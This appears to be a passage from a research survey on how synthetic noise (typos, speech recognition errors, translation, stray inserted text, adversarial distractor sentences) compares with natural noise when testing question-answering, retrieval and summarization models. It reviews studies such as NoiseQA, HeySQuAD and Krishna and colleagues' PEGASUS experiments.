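Punctuation also complicates the speech figures, because recognisers typically leave it out. Removing it from the clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points, two thirds of its loss with the synthetic voice. If this part of the loss is the same for both kinds of voice, the remaining errors lowered the score by 0.15 points per point of word error with the synthetic voice and 0.41 with human speakers. The recogniser made more errors on human speech, and by this estimate those errors were also more harmful on average. The amount of noise would then explain the results almost completely for keyboards but only partly for speech.

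The division makes little sense for translation, because a good paraphrase counts as several word errors. Professional German translations had a higher word error rate than back-translations but did slightly less harm. A native speaker reviewed 100 questions translated from Hindi that BERT got wrong, and judged that 30 were paraphrases with the same answer. Others were grammatical questions about something else. For example, a question about which market the Grainger Market replaced became one about which market had replaced it. BERT gets no credit for answering the translated question correctly, because the user wanted to know something different.

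### How close the human versions are to real use

Copying a question leaves out most of the mistakes people make when they write one. Ravichander and colleagues found 124 unintended non-standard spellings in 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers and attributed only 31 to typing slips. The writers may have believed the other 93, many of them misplaced apostrophes, were correct. But most users can see what they type and correct it. The retyping test could therefore overstate or understate the loss in real use.

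The synthetic keyboard noise is a poor match for the typing slips in the same sample. The program only replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and just one of the 31 slips was of that kind. Ten were missing letters, nine were swapped adjacent letters and five were extra letters. Karpukhin and colleagues also found that deleting letters was the most useful edit in their training noise.

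Misspellings taken from Wikipedia may have given a closer estimate. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the filtered Wikipedia misspellings into 2,716 questions that contained at least one of the listed words, and BERT's score fell by 6.1 points. They expect a similar loss with real users. However, every one of these questions contained an error, compared with about half of the retyped ones. Scaling the loss by that share gives 3.1 points, close to the 2.8 that BERT lost on the retyped questions. The two sets of questions differ and the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that a list of human errors can give a reasonable estimate when the tester knows what share of questions contain one.

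BERT's scores on spoken questions depend heavily on who is speaking. When four people read the same 100 questions, BERT scored 33.0, 59.8, 65.6 and 67.3 on the recogniser's transcripts. Across eight synthetic voices, with American, British, Australian and Indian accents, its scores on the full set ranged only from 70.6 to 77.4, so even the lowest was above the best score for a human speaker. Ravichander and colleagues did not control the recording conditions, so the score of 33.0 could be due to a microphone as easily as to an accent. A different group of volunteers could also have produced quite a different average.

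Translation noise similarly varies with the user's language. BERT scored 79.98 on questions translated from German, 75.45 from Arabic and 71.03 from Thai. Back-translation through German predicts the drop in score for German users to within a point, but less than half of the drop for Thai users.

### Rankings of models and remedies

Model rankings on synthetic noise matched those on natural noise in these tests. Ravichander and colleagues also tested BiDAF, an older question answering model, and BiDAF-ELMo, which adds word representations from a language model. The four models ranked in the same order on all six noisy versions, with RoBERTa first, then BERT, BiDAF-ELMo and BiDAF. BERT scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on the clean questions, so without the synthetic tests, a developer would have wrongly expected BERT to do better on noisy ones.

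Ranking the models by how much they lost is harder, as the image studies found. For speech, the order was the same with synthetic and human voices, with RoBERTa losing least, followed by BiDAF-ELMo, BiDAF and BERT. For keyboards, BERT and BiDAF-ELMo swapped places between synthetic and human noise. For translation, BiDAF had the second-smallest loss on the synthetic version and the largest on the human one, but the differences were only a point or two.

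Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence in *HeySQuAD*. They recorded SQuAD questions with twelve speakers and with a synthetic voice, and tested six models trained on clean text. Ranking the models by score gave the same order on both sets of transcripts, as did ranking them by how far their scores fell from those on clean questions. Clean scores would have been a poor guide to performance on the transcripts. ALBERT-large came second on clean questions, with 91.49, but last on both sets of transcripts, with 65.05 for the synthetic voice and 62.01 for the human speakers.

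Remedies for typos transferred much less well. Ravichander and colleagues retrained BERT on a mix of clean questions and questions with synthetic noise. They also tried a program that repaired questions by replacing any noun or adjective missing from the paragraph with the most similar word in it. The F1 scores below come from a separate experiment, in which the untreated model scored slightly higher on random typos than in the main comparison.

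| Remedy | Clean | Random typos | Retyped by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.66 | 74.43 | 81.84 |
| Training on random typos | 83.89 | 78.83 | 82.22 |
| Training on synthetic speech errors | 83.41 | 76.65 | 82.43 |
| Training on typos, speech and translation errors | 80.64 | 77.63 | 78.55 |
| Repair of nouns and adjectives | 84.77 | 74.34 | 82.60 |

Training on random typos raised the score by 4.4 points on synthetic typos but only 0.4 on typos made by people. Training on all three kinds of noise gained 3.2 points in the synthetic test but lowered the score on retyped questions by 3.3. It lowered the score on clean questions by four points, and about half of the retyped questions are clean. The repair program did not help on random typos. It had the best result of the five on retyped questions, though its lead is too small to mean much. An ordinary spellchecker beat all five, raising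 the score on retyped questions by 1.4 points.

Training on synthetic speech errors was far more useful, raising BERT's score on human speech from 67.13 to 75.89. Adding a question mark to the end of each transcript achieved most of this gain without the training, raising the score by 6.5 points.

### Finding passages for spoken questions

In SQuAD, each question comes with the paragraph that contains the answer. Most practical systems first have to find that paragraph, using a retriever that picks a few passages out of millions. In *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022) studied how spoken questions affect this step. They found no dataset of such questions, so they made one from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches whose answers are in Wikipedia. They used Google's synthetic voice to read the questions aloud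 and the speech recogniser wav2vec 2.0 to transcribe them.

They also recorded four people reading 700 of the questions. The speakers came from France, Greece, India and Russia, and all used English daily but were not native speakers. The speakers could skip questions with words they couldn't pronounce, which probably removed some of the hardest names. Even so, the recogniser got 39.6% of their words wrong, compared with 20.7% for the synthetic American voice on the full test set.

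Sidiropoulos and colleagues measured answer recall at 5, the percentage of questions for which the answer appears in the first five passages retrieved. They tested a dense retriever, which converts questions and passages into vectors and finds the closest matches. All scores below are for the same 700 questions.

| Training questions | Synthetic US voice | Human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 38.88 | 16.64 |
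| Clean and with keyboard typos | 46.91 | 24.82 |
| Clean and with synthetic speech errors | 55.38 | 29.98 |

The remedies rank in the same order in both columns, and that order holds when the retriever returns 20 or 100 passages. Their gains are also similar. Training on typos added about 8 points with either kind of voice, while training on synthetic speech errors added 16.5 with the synthetic voice and 13.3 with human speakers. But scores were much lower with human speakers, where even the best retriever scored nine points lower than the untreated one did with the synthetic voice.

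Sidiropoulos and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic speech errors does not generalise well to human speech. This is correct for someone deciding whether the system is ready for use, but too pessimistic for someone choosing between remedies, who could have used the synthetic test to find the right one and estimate its benefit fairly closely.

The number of errors again seems to explain most of the difference in recall. The published results don't include the retriever's score on clean versions of the 700 questions, but it scored 66.26 on the full test set. Relative to that score, the untreated retriever lost about 1.3 points of recall per point of word error with both kinds of voice.

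### Accents and recognisers

The comparison between a synthetic American voice and four non-native speakers mixes the effect of accent with the effects of human hesitations, microphones and surroundings. Accent affects scores even among synthetic voices. The retriever trained on errors from the American voice scored 54.84 on that voice, 53.54 on an Australian one and 46.37 on an Indian one. NoiseQA has the same confound, since its three main speakers were two Indians and a Russian.

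Wu and colleagues' recordings help to separate the two causes, because all twelve speakers were native English speakers, whom they describe as having no accent. Their six models scored 2.1 to 4.5 F1 points lower on human speech than on synthetic speech, while the four models in NoiseQA scored 7.8 to 9.9 points lower. The comparison is loose, because the datasets overlap only partly and the recognisers differ, but it suggests that a good part of the gap in NoiseQA came from accents or recording conditions. Synthetic training data was also almost as good as human data where the accents were closer. Tested on human speech, RoBERTa-large scored 89.01 after training on transcripts of the synthetic voice and 89.14 after training on transcripts of people.

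When people who are easy to understand read questions aloud, the results may be no different from those with a synthetic voice. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) compared a synthetic voice with three people reading 100 school mathematics problems to GPT-4o-Mini-Audio, a model that processes sound without a transcript. The model's accuracy was 95.00% with the synthetic voice and averaged 95.67% with the people.

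The choice of recogniser made a larger difference than the choice between human and machine speech. Wu and colleagues first used a small recogniser that got 27% of the human speakers' words wrong. When they used Whisper, a much larger recogniser from OpenAI that got under 5% wrong, the score of RoBERTa-large trained only on clean text rose from 77.67 to 92.15, compared with 93.71 on the written questions. Training on transcripts of human speech had added 11.5 points with the small recogniser, but added less than 0.1 with Whisper. The losses that Ravichander, Sidiropoulos and their colleagues measured, and the gains from their remedies, thus partly reflect the recognisers available at the time.

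Newer speech recognisers still get many words wrong for some speakers. Bao ran a later version of Whisper on 500 recordings of Nigerian English and found a word error rate of 28.9%, compared with 17.1% for a synthetic Nigerian voice reading test questions. The recordings contain general speech, so the sentences differ as well as the voices. The higher rate on real speech confirms that the synthetic voice did not exaggerate the number of errors, but it does not show that the four question answering systems would lose as much performance, or in the same order, with real Nigerian users.

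In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and compared the error rates of several speech recognisers on the copies and the originals. They then calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's true error rate as well as the copies did. For copies in one program's standard voice, the number was about nine. When they cloned each speaker's voice with another program and added the original recording's background noise and sound quality, it rose to 122 with six recognisers and 70 with nineteen. These figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 122 runs from 49 to 239), but the improvement over the standard voice is large.

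With the cloning program that gave the best result, even the standard voice ranked the six recognisers in the same order as the real recordings did. Synthetic recordings were less reliable for identifying difficult sentences. One program's standard voice was 5.7 points easier to recognise than the real speakers, while another's was 4.5 points harder than the speakers in a second collection. Testers therefore cannot assume that synthetic speech is always too easy and add a fixed allowance. Tuncer and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of real recordings and using it both to choose the voices and to report how far the synthetic results can be trusted.

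### Typing and talking to language models

In August 2026, *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* returned to the comparison between typing and speech, using large language models. The study alters questions in seventeen ways, eleven for speech and six for typing. It tests five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks: three of arithmetic problems, one of programming tasks and two of multiple-choice questions. Each altered question is compared with its clean original, and the experiment produced 550,000 scored answers.

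The table shows some of the average losses, as percentages of accuracy on clean questions. The average in the last column includes only altered questions that another language model judged to have kept their meaning.

| Change to the question | All questions | Questions with the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational speech | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Conversational speech with fillers removed | 7.6 | 6.7 |
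| Prepared speech | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Speech compressed into a short written question | 24.1 | 14.9 |
| Random letter replaced | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Neighbouring key | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Two letters swapped | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Missing space | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The average loss is 9.7% for six kinds of spoken input and 3.0% for the six kinds of typing error. Without the compressed questions, the spoken average falls to 6.8%, and after removing the questions whose meaning had changed it is 5.9%, against 2.7% for typing. The judge found that only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning, so part of the loss attributed to them comes from labels that no longer fit the questions.

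The comparison also depends on how many typos the program makes. When the researchers varied this, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error. With an error in every word, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by 30 to 40 points. As with the synthetic half of NoiseQA, a different error rate could have made typing look more or less harmful than speech. But people who retyped questions without seeing their own input got fewer than one word in ten wrong, a rate that has little effect on these models, so the mild result for typing is plausible for real users.

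The spoken inputs are further from real use. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote each written question to sound spoken, without any recorded speech or speech recogniser, producing text such as "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper". The prompt specified how many hesitations to include, at rates meant to match podcasts and lectures. Nobody compared the results with recordings of people asking the same questions. The transcripts also lack the misheard names that hurt performance so much in Bao's tests.

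The compressed version is meant to represent dictation tools that tidy up what a user says before sending it on. It shows the effect of one small model told to make the question as short and direct as possible. The study did not test any commercial tools, which may use better models and gentler instructions. The title also mentions "agents", but the experiments consist of single questions with no tools or follow-up.

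The researchers built a program to pass the questions through a synthetic voice and a recogniser, but left this test out of the reported results. They argue that a synthetic voice is so clear that the transcript would hardly differ from the original text. This is true of some combinations of voice and recogniser but not all. In Bao's hardest case, Whisper had a word error rate of 13.6% on a synthetic American voice, though that figure counts differences in punctuation as errors. The researchers are right that recordings of people would be better. They chose rewriting because it works on any written benchmark without speakers or audio.

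The study is most useful for showing how the losses arise. Deleting the fillers from conversational questions did not restore accuracy, so words like "um" cannot be the whole problem. The researchers read through 20 arithmetic problems that one model solved in written form but failed in conversational form, and found no calculation errors. In eleven cases the model had dropped a fact or attached it to the wrong thing, for example treating 1,000 plays as the shared limit of two DVDs when each could be played 1,000 times. Spoken questions string their facts together in one long sentence, without the full stops that separate them in a written question. In three other cases, rewriting the problem in conversational form had changed its meaning.

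Written reasoning before the answer helped Qwen3-8B more with misspelled questions than with reworded ones. The researchers tested the model on 164 arithmetic problems with and without this reasoning. With it, the loss from neighbouring-key errors fell from 6.8 points to 1.8, and the loss from random letters disappeared. The loss from conversational speech only fell from 6.4 to 5.5, and the loss from compressed questions rose from 27.0 to 33.5. This may be because a model can work out what a misspelled word was meant to be but cannot recover a fact that the rewriting removed. The result comes from one small model and one type of problem, and the researchers rely more on the order of these losses than on their size.

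## Stray text inserted into documents to be summarised

Stray text in a document adds words that do not belong in the summary but leaves every original word intact, unlike typos and speech recognition errors, which damage words that a system needs. Krishna and colleagues measured how much this additive noise harms a summarizer and tested whether a program could find and delete it. The way they inserted the noise made it easier to remove than much of the noise that occurs in actual use.

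### How the noisy documents were made

Krishna and colleagues used four kinds of stray text: lines of Python code, emoji, web addresses, and random sentences from C4, a large collection of web text. They inserted each piece between two sentences of the document, choosing each position independently and with equal probability. The noise made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the resulting input.

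For noise to make up a share *r* of the final text, the program must add *Lr*/(1 − *r*) tokens to a document of *L* tokens. The four settings, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, therefore add about 21, 44, 133 and 400 tokens to a 400-token article. At the highest setting, the summarizer's input is 800 tokens long and half of it is noise, so if the noise consists of random sentences, there is roughly one for every real sentence.

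Poor extraction can produce input that is almost half stray text. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) tested extractors on about 200 web pages whose main text people had picked out by hand. On average, only 57% of the text kept by ReadabilityJS, a popular open-source extractor, belonged to the main text, so a summarizer would get about 43% stray text. A language model that received each page's text and HTML tags reached 90%, which would leave about 10% stray text. Foley's results for news articles suggest that good extractors leave closer to 10% than 43%, so the 5% and 10% settings are probably a more useful guide for a developer who has chosen an extractor carefully.

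The content of the noise is less realistic than its amount. Akbiyik and colleagues list text that their system removed from real pages, including a photo agency's credit, a timestamp, an invitation to join a newsletter and a teaser for another article. Krishna and colleagues chose code and emoji with chatrooms and social media in mind, but inserted all four kinds of noise into all their datasets, including news.

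### Losses and stock summaries

Krishna and colleagues tested three sizes of PEGASUS, with 50, 200 and 500 million parameters, using versions trained separately on each of four datasets: XSum and CNN/DailyMail (news), SAMSum (short chat conversations) and RedditTIFU-long (Reddit posts). The table gives some of the ROUGE-1 scores with 50% noise, before and after their filter removed the text it classified as noise.

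| Dataset and model size | Stray text | Clean | Noisy | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, small | Code | 43.35 | 31.54 | 38.72 |
| XSum, small | Emoji | 43.35 | 31.79 | 42.94 |
| XSum, large | Code | 48.92 | 47.53 | 48.55 |
| SAMSum, large | Random sentences | 53.50 | 42.22 | 50.40 |
| RedditTIFU-long, middle | Emoji | 26.74 | 20.09 | 21.95 |
| CNN/DailyMail, small | Emoji | 44.50 | 43.97 | 44.14 |
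| CNN/DailyMail, small | Code | 44.50 | 36.74 | 33.64 |

The same noise can have a large or small effect depending on the model and dataset. Inserted code lowered the small XSum model's score by 11.8 points but the large one's by only 1.4. Random sentences in SAMSum affected both sizes about equally, lowering the small model's score by 10.8 points and the large one's by 11.3. Emoji hardly affected scores on CNN/DailyMail but lowered the small XSum model's by 11.6 points, although both datasets consist of news.

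Krishna and colleagues suspect that emoji and web addresses do less harm on average because the models had already seen them in training. If so, a small loss reflects the training data and may not hold for a model trained on other text. The explanation fits SAMSum, whose chats probably contain emoji and where emoji lowered the models' scores by 0.2 to 1.3 points. It fits the two news datasets less well, since neither is an obvious source of emoji.

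Inserting random sentences may not preserve the label, because an ordinary English sentence, unlike a line of code, could be part of the conversation. When such sentences make up half of the text, a good summary of the input might mention some of them, which would lower its ROUGE score. Part of the 11-point loss on SAMSum may therefore come from reference summaries that no longer fit the input.

On XSum and RedditTIFU-long, the models' output sometimes had nothing to do with the document. With 50% code, the middle-sized XSum model produced a single full stop as its summary 145 times, "A chronology of key events:" 108 times and "All images are copyrighted." 62 times. On the clean versions of the same articles, it produced these outputs once, never and seven times. The copyright notice was the reference summary of 39 training articles, and the model had learned to write it. The notice is natural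 noise of the kind that Kryściński and colleagues found in other summarization datasets.

These failures explain only part of the loss. The five most common stock summaries appeared 329 times on the noisy validation articles. If that set is about as large as the test set of 7,516 articles, they make up about 4% of the summaries. Even if all of them scored zero, they would account for only about two of the 8.3 ROUGE-1 points this model lost when code was inserted, so most of the loss must come from summaries that look more normal.

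### A filter that looks for unusual sentences

The filter needs no examples of the noise. It uses the summarizer's encoder, which converts each input token into a vector before the decoder writes the summary. Krishna and colleagues first average each sentence's token vectors to get one vector *z* per sentence. They do this for sentences from the summarizer's training documents and sentences from C4, then fit a Gaussian distribution to each group. Each distribution has a mean *μ*, the centre of the group, and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how widely the group spreads in each direction.

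The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sentence lies from a group's centre relative to that spread. The noise score is the difference between two such distances, in their squared form:

$$S(z) = (z-\mu_{in})^T\Sigma_{in}^{-1}(z-\mu_{in}) - (z-\mu_0)^T\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0),$$

where "in" stands for the training documents and 0 for C4. With only one dimension, each term would be the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. A sentence three standard deviations from typical news and one from typical web text would score 9 − 1 = 8, and the filter would suspect it. A sentence that is odd by both standards, at three deviations from each, would score zero. Subtracting the second distance thus keeps the filter from deleting a sentence merely because it is unusual.

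To set the filter's threshold, Krishna and colleagues score the sentences of clean documents and take the score that 99% of them fall below. The filter then deletes every sentence in a new document that scores higher. On clean input, this removes about one sentence in a hundred.

The filter recovered more than half of the loss in nine of the 16 combinations of dataset and noise type. It worked best on emoji in XSum, where the small model regained 11.2 of the 11.6 points it had lost. With random sentences in SAMSum, the large model regained 8.2 of the 11.3 points it had lost. But in CNN/DailyMail, filtering out code lowered the small model's score by a further 3.1 points and the middle-sized model's by 1.9.

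A likely reason is that the filter deleted too much of the article. The encoder computes each token's vector from the whole input, and Krishna and colleagues found that genuine sentences get higher noise scores when noise surrounds them. A threshold that removes 1% of sentences from a clean article will therefore remove a larger share of the genuine sentences from a noisy one. They also found that, across all their settings, summaries usually got worse when less than about 70% of the deleted text was noise, even if the filter had caught nearly all the noise.

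That comparison was possible only because a program had inserted the noise and recorded which tokens it added. The researchers also used this record to calculate how often a randomly chosen stray token scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. This happened 89% to 91% of the time for code, web addresses and random sentences, and 83% of the time for emoji.

Better noise detection also did not reliably produce better summaries. Krishna and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 for detecting noise, which requires labelled examples, and in many cases the summaries got worse. F1 treats wrong deletions and missed noise as equally bad, but wrong deletions are often more harmful because a summarizer can't restore a missing fact, while it can often ignore a stray sentence.

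### Why the test suits the filter

The program inserted noise only between sentences, and the filter removes only whole sentences, so a perfect filter could restore the original document exactly. In the examples that Krishna and colleagues print, every inserted line of code and web address ends in a full stop, even lines such as "if getextent:", where no programmer would put one. The full stop helps the sentence splitter separate the noise from the article. If a real web address appeared in the middle of a sentence, the filter could remove it only by deleting the whole sentence.

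Text cleaners for real web pages have to make smaller edits. *UltraX* (2026) uses a language model to clean web pages for training other models. Its instructions include operations for deleting whole lines and for replacing a fragment within a line.

Scanned documents are a worse match, because their errors are inside the words. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025) gives two extracts from scanned eighteenth-century books. In one, 4% of the characters are wrong and "picture" has become "pi&ure". In the other, 19% are wrong and almost every phrase is garbled. A filter that deletes sentences wouldn't help with either extract, since it would have to keep the errors or delete the text along with them. Errors are also spread thinly across most scans. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, detectors flagged a median of 1.59% of the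 words in each scanned document and 20.89% in the worst one. The collection had already been partly cleaned, so raw scans may contain more errors.

The filter may have had a second advantage, because it compares each sentence with typical C4 text, and two of the four kinds of noise, the random sentences and the web addresses, came from C4. This cannot be the main reason for its success, because it detected code almost as well. But the filter might well leave in a teaser for another news story, which would resemble the news articles more than it resembles general web text.

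The threshold also depends partly on the test noise. Krishna and colleagues tested six ways of setting it, using documents with inserted noise, and recommended the one with the largest average gain. The threshold's value for a given model depends only on clean text, but they chose the 99th percentile based on results with these four kinds of noise.

#### Documents that were too long

Many summarizers accept only a limited number of tokens and discard the rest. Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens and a program mixes 800 tokens of noise into an 800-token article. The first 1,024 tokens then contain only about 512 from the article, and the summarizer discards the other 288 or so. If a filter removes the noise first, the whole article fits. The score then rises partly because the summarizer receives the end of the article, and not only because the stray text is gone.

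To separate the effect of stray text from the effect of cutting off the input, Krishna and colleagues dropped every document longer than half the model's input limit. This left 83.8% of the SAMSum test set and about two thirds of XSum and RedditTIFU-long, but only 25.6% of CNN/DailyMail. The CNN/DailyMail results therefore apply only to short news articles. For a system that cuts off its input, the test probably understates both the harm done by stray text and the benefit of removing it.

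Current models that accept very long inputs rarely have this problem, so the exclusion makes the test more relevant to them. Smaller models can still run out of space. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, had to split most of their meeting transcripts into segments for two of the four language models they tested.

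Krishna and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, with a single random draw of the noise. A loss of 11 points over thousands of articles is very unlikely to be due to chance in that draw. Smaller differences could be, such as the 0.3 points that the small SAMSum model lost when the filter removed emoji from 686 conversations.

### Current models and transcribed speech

PEGASUS dates from 2020, and language models with many times its parameters now do much of the summarising. Most of the recent evidence about noisy documents concerns speech transcripts. Researchers don't need to manufacture noise for these, because a person and a speech recogniser can transcribe the same recording, giving a clean and a naturally noisy version of the same document.

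*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) used office meetings of about six minutes each. Gemini 2.0 Flash summarized the transcripts from competing speech recognition systems, and GPT-4o rated the summaries against the correct transcript. The systems' error rates ranged from about 11% to about 70%, but most differences between the ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

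The researchers also made synthetic transcripts by deleting each word of the correct transcript with a probability of 50%. This gave an error rate of 49.83% and clearly lowered the ratings, although real errors at a higher rate did little harm.

Part of the explanation is that the error rate includes words the system recognised correctly but attributed to the wrong speaker, and counts each as two errors. When the researchers shuffled the speakers' names and left every word intact, the error rate was 114%, but the ratings did not fall appreciably. Random deletion, however, removes names and decisions as readily as "um". A tester who matched synthetic noise to real noise by this rate alone would greatly overestimate the loss.

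Shapira and colleagues found less tolerance of transcription errors. They had a synthetic voice read transcripts of longer meetings, added echo and increasing office noise, and passed the recordings through a speech recogniser. Summaries by the four language models became significantly worse at a word error rate of about 20% on average, with thresholds for individual models ranging from 7% to 30%. The two results may be compatible, because Shapira and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare summaries in pairs, and a judge can consistently choose the better of two summaries even when both would score four out of five.

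Their test also shows that noise can change the ranking of models. The judge ranked GPT-4o-mini's summaries first among the four models when the transcripts had few errors, but last when there were many. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, so the first-place ranking is a little suspect. The researchers also corrected one type of word at a time. Per correction, fixing names helped most for three of the four models, which is consistent with Bao's experiments, where misheard names damaged question answering.

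Results for medical conversations are less reassuring than those for office meetings. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) had models write clinical notes from human and automatic transcripts of 44 real consultations at a Thai clinic. Every model, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote less complete and less well-supported notes from the automatic transcripts. Quality generally fell more for the small models the researchers had trained for the task than for the large commercial models. For models trained with the researchers' method, the conversation supported 85% to 90% of the statements in notes written from human transcripts, but the reported figure for automatic transcripts is 72.7%.

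These small models scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro for completeness on the human transcripts, so testing only on those transcripts would have missed their weakness. The researchers trained the models on human or synthetic transcripts and suggest that the models need training that better prepares them for recognition errors.

The choice of score can determine whether a loss appears at all. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), summaries of automatically transcribed medical conversations were no worse than summaries of human transcripts according to BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of a reference, but a language model acting as judge scored them two to five points lower on average. In *SAUCE* (2026), GPT-4o summarised conversations that had been automatically transcribed and then machine-translated. A measure of how much content the summaries covered fell by almost half,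 while the faithfulness score stayed above 90%. The main problem was apparently omission, which can leave a summary fluent and free of false statements. Krishna and colleagues relied on ROUGE, which was enough to show PEGASUS failing badly but might miss much of the loss in current models' summaries.

### Stray text in medical records

The closest recent counterpart to the PEGASUS experiments is *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026). Liu and colleagues inserted extra notes at random points between the existing notes in the records of 300 hospital stays, then asked seven language models to summarize each stay. The extra notes made up between 5% and 50% of the resulting record, calculated as in Krishna and colleagues' work. Some contained generic template text, some contained passages copied from earlier notes, and others were summaries of the earlier notes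 written by a language model.

Template text and copied passages made little difference to the main model tested, even when they filled half the record. Inserting generated summaries made the output somewhat worse. When they made up a quarter of the record, ROUGE-L was 0.66 to 1.13 points lower, depending on the model, than with copied text of the same length. When they made up half, a language model rated the main model's summaries 0.43 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than those written from records with template text.

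These losses are far smaller than those of PEGASUS. Hospital notes and news articles are too different for a direct comparison, and a separate note of template text is easier to ignore than a line of code in the middle of a story. Still, the result suggests that current models can ignore a good deal of irrelevant text. If so, code, emoji and web addresses would be too easy a test for them.

The generated notes were harmful because of their content. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the copied passages in its own words, and this had almost no effect on the scores. The generated notes led the models to write longer summaries with more claims that were absent from the doctor's version, about five extra per summary at 50%. Few claims contradicted the doctor's version, so some of the measured loss may come from true details that the doctor chose to leave out.

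In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted much less text, typically 16 words. They reworded a passage in one note and then added a possible diagnosis that, according to the hospital's codes and a text search, appeared nowhere in the record. Adding a diagnosis that often accompanies the patient's main illness caused it to appear in 24.6% of the main model's summaries, compared with 16.1% for unrelated diagnoses. The models almost always presented the diagnosis as tentative, as the note had.

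ROUGE-L changed by only 0.02 and −0.03 points, so the metric can show no drop in robustness even when a quarter of the summaries contain a potentially dangerous error. The 24.6% figure needs some caution, because a clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses lacked support in the record. But seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of these were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. A filter that looks for unusual sentences would probably miss these additions, since they read like ordinary clinical notes.

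### Filtering real documents

Krishna and colleagues left filtering real noisy documents to future work. Others have since filtered such documents, but the published tests measure how clean the text becomes, not how good the summaries are.

Akbiyik and colleagues built the system most similar to the PEGASUS filter. It converts each segment of a web page into a vector and compares it with a vector for the page's title and description. The segments with the closest vectors form the core of the document. The system then deletes any other segment that is too far from the core or too close to known kinds of stray text, such as advertisements and legal notices. It processes millions of pages a day for an advertising technology company. The table shows its results on the 200 hand-marked pages.

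| Extractor | Share of kept text that is main text | Share of main text kept | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with HTML tags | 0.895 | 0.711 | 0.765 |
| Akbiyik and colleagues' system | 0.700 | 0.840 | 0.732 |
| ReadabilityJS | 0.569 | 0.936 | 0.678 |

The language model has the highest F-score, although it discards 29% of the main text. ReadabilityJS has the lowest but discards only 6%. For summarization, the ranking could well be reversed, because Krishna and colleagues found that wrong deletions do more harm than leftover noise, and the hospital experiment suggests that current models cope well with irrelevant text. *UltraX* applies the same principle to training data by instructing the model to keep any text it is unsure about. Nobody seems to have compared summaries from the three kinds of extractor, so the best choice for a summarizer is still unknown.

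For scanned text, the usual remedy is to correct the errors. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) used language models to correct text from scanned newspapers and reduced the word error rate to 4.93% with the best combination of scanner software and model. Word error rate, too, measures the accuracy of the text. The remaining errors could matter a lot or very little, depending on whether they fall on names and figures.

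A test on natural noise would not take enormous effort. Foley's web pages already have their main text marked, and running several extractors on them produces real stray text where it naturally occurs. If someone wrote summaries for a few hundred of the articles, researchers could compare a summarizer's output on the marked text, the extracted text and the filtered text. The results would need updating occasionally because extractors and pages both change, so the stray text that reaches a summarizer may differ from year to year. *Dripper* (2025) notes that extractors based on hand-written rules need constant maintenance to keep up with web design.

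## Where in the input the noise is placed

Krishna and colleagues' program scattered stray text at random points in an article, so its results average over positions where noise may do quite different amounts of harm. A program that always puts noise in the same place measures the harm at that place only, and a model trained on such noise may simply learn where it is.

### A distracting sentence at the end

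In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. The sentence resembled an answer to the question but did not answer it. For a question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and one model changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

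A program writes these distractors by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, choosing a fake answer of the right type, and combining the altered question with the fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar, producing up to five versions, and discard any that answer the question. The test runs the model on every remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The average F1 score of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

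Such a distractor is much harsher than accidental noise like a cookie banner, which isn't worded to resemble the reader's question or chosen from five candidates as the most confusing. When Jia and Liang picked one of the approved versions at random, the sixteen models averaged 46.6, so choosing the worst version accounts for about ten of the 39 points lost. The other 29 depend on wording that imitates the question. People lost only 3.4 points on the same questions with the randomly picked sentences.

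Jia and Liang add their distractor sentences at the end of the paragraph, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". They point out that a distractor at the front would take the place of the topic sentence, and that one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. These are good reasons to use the end if the label is to stay correct, but the choice meant that every distractor in the main test was in the same place.

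When they trained BiDAF on paragraphs with distractors, its score on the test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, not far below its 75.1 on clean paragraphs. They then moved the distractor to the front and used a new set of fake answers, and the score dropped to 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the model without this training. They suspected that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the familiar fake answers. Because they had changed the position and the fake answers at the same time, they could not tell which mattered more.

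### Training with distractors in different places

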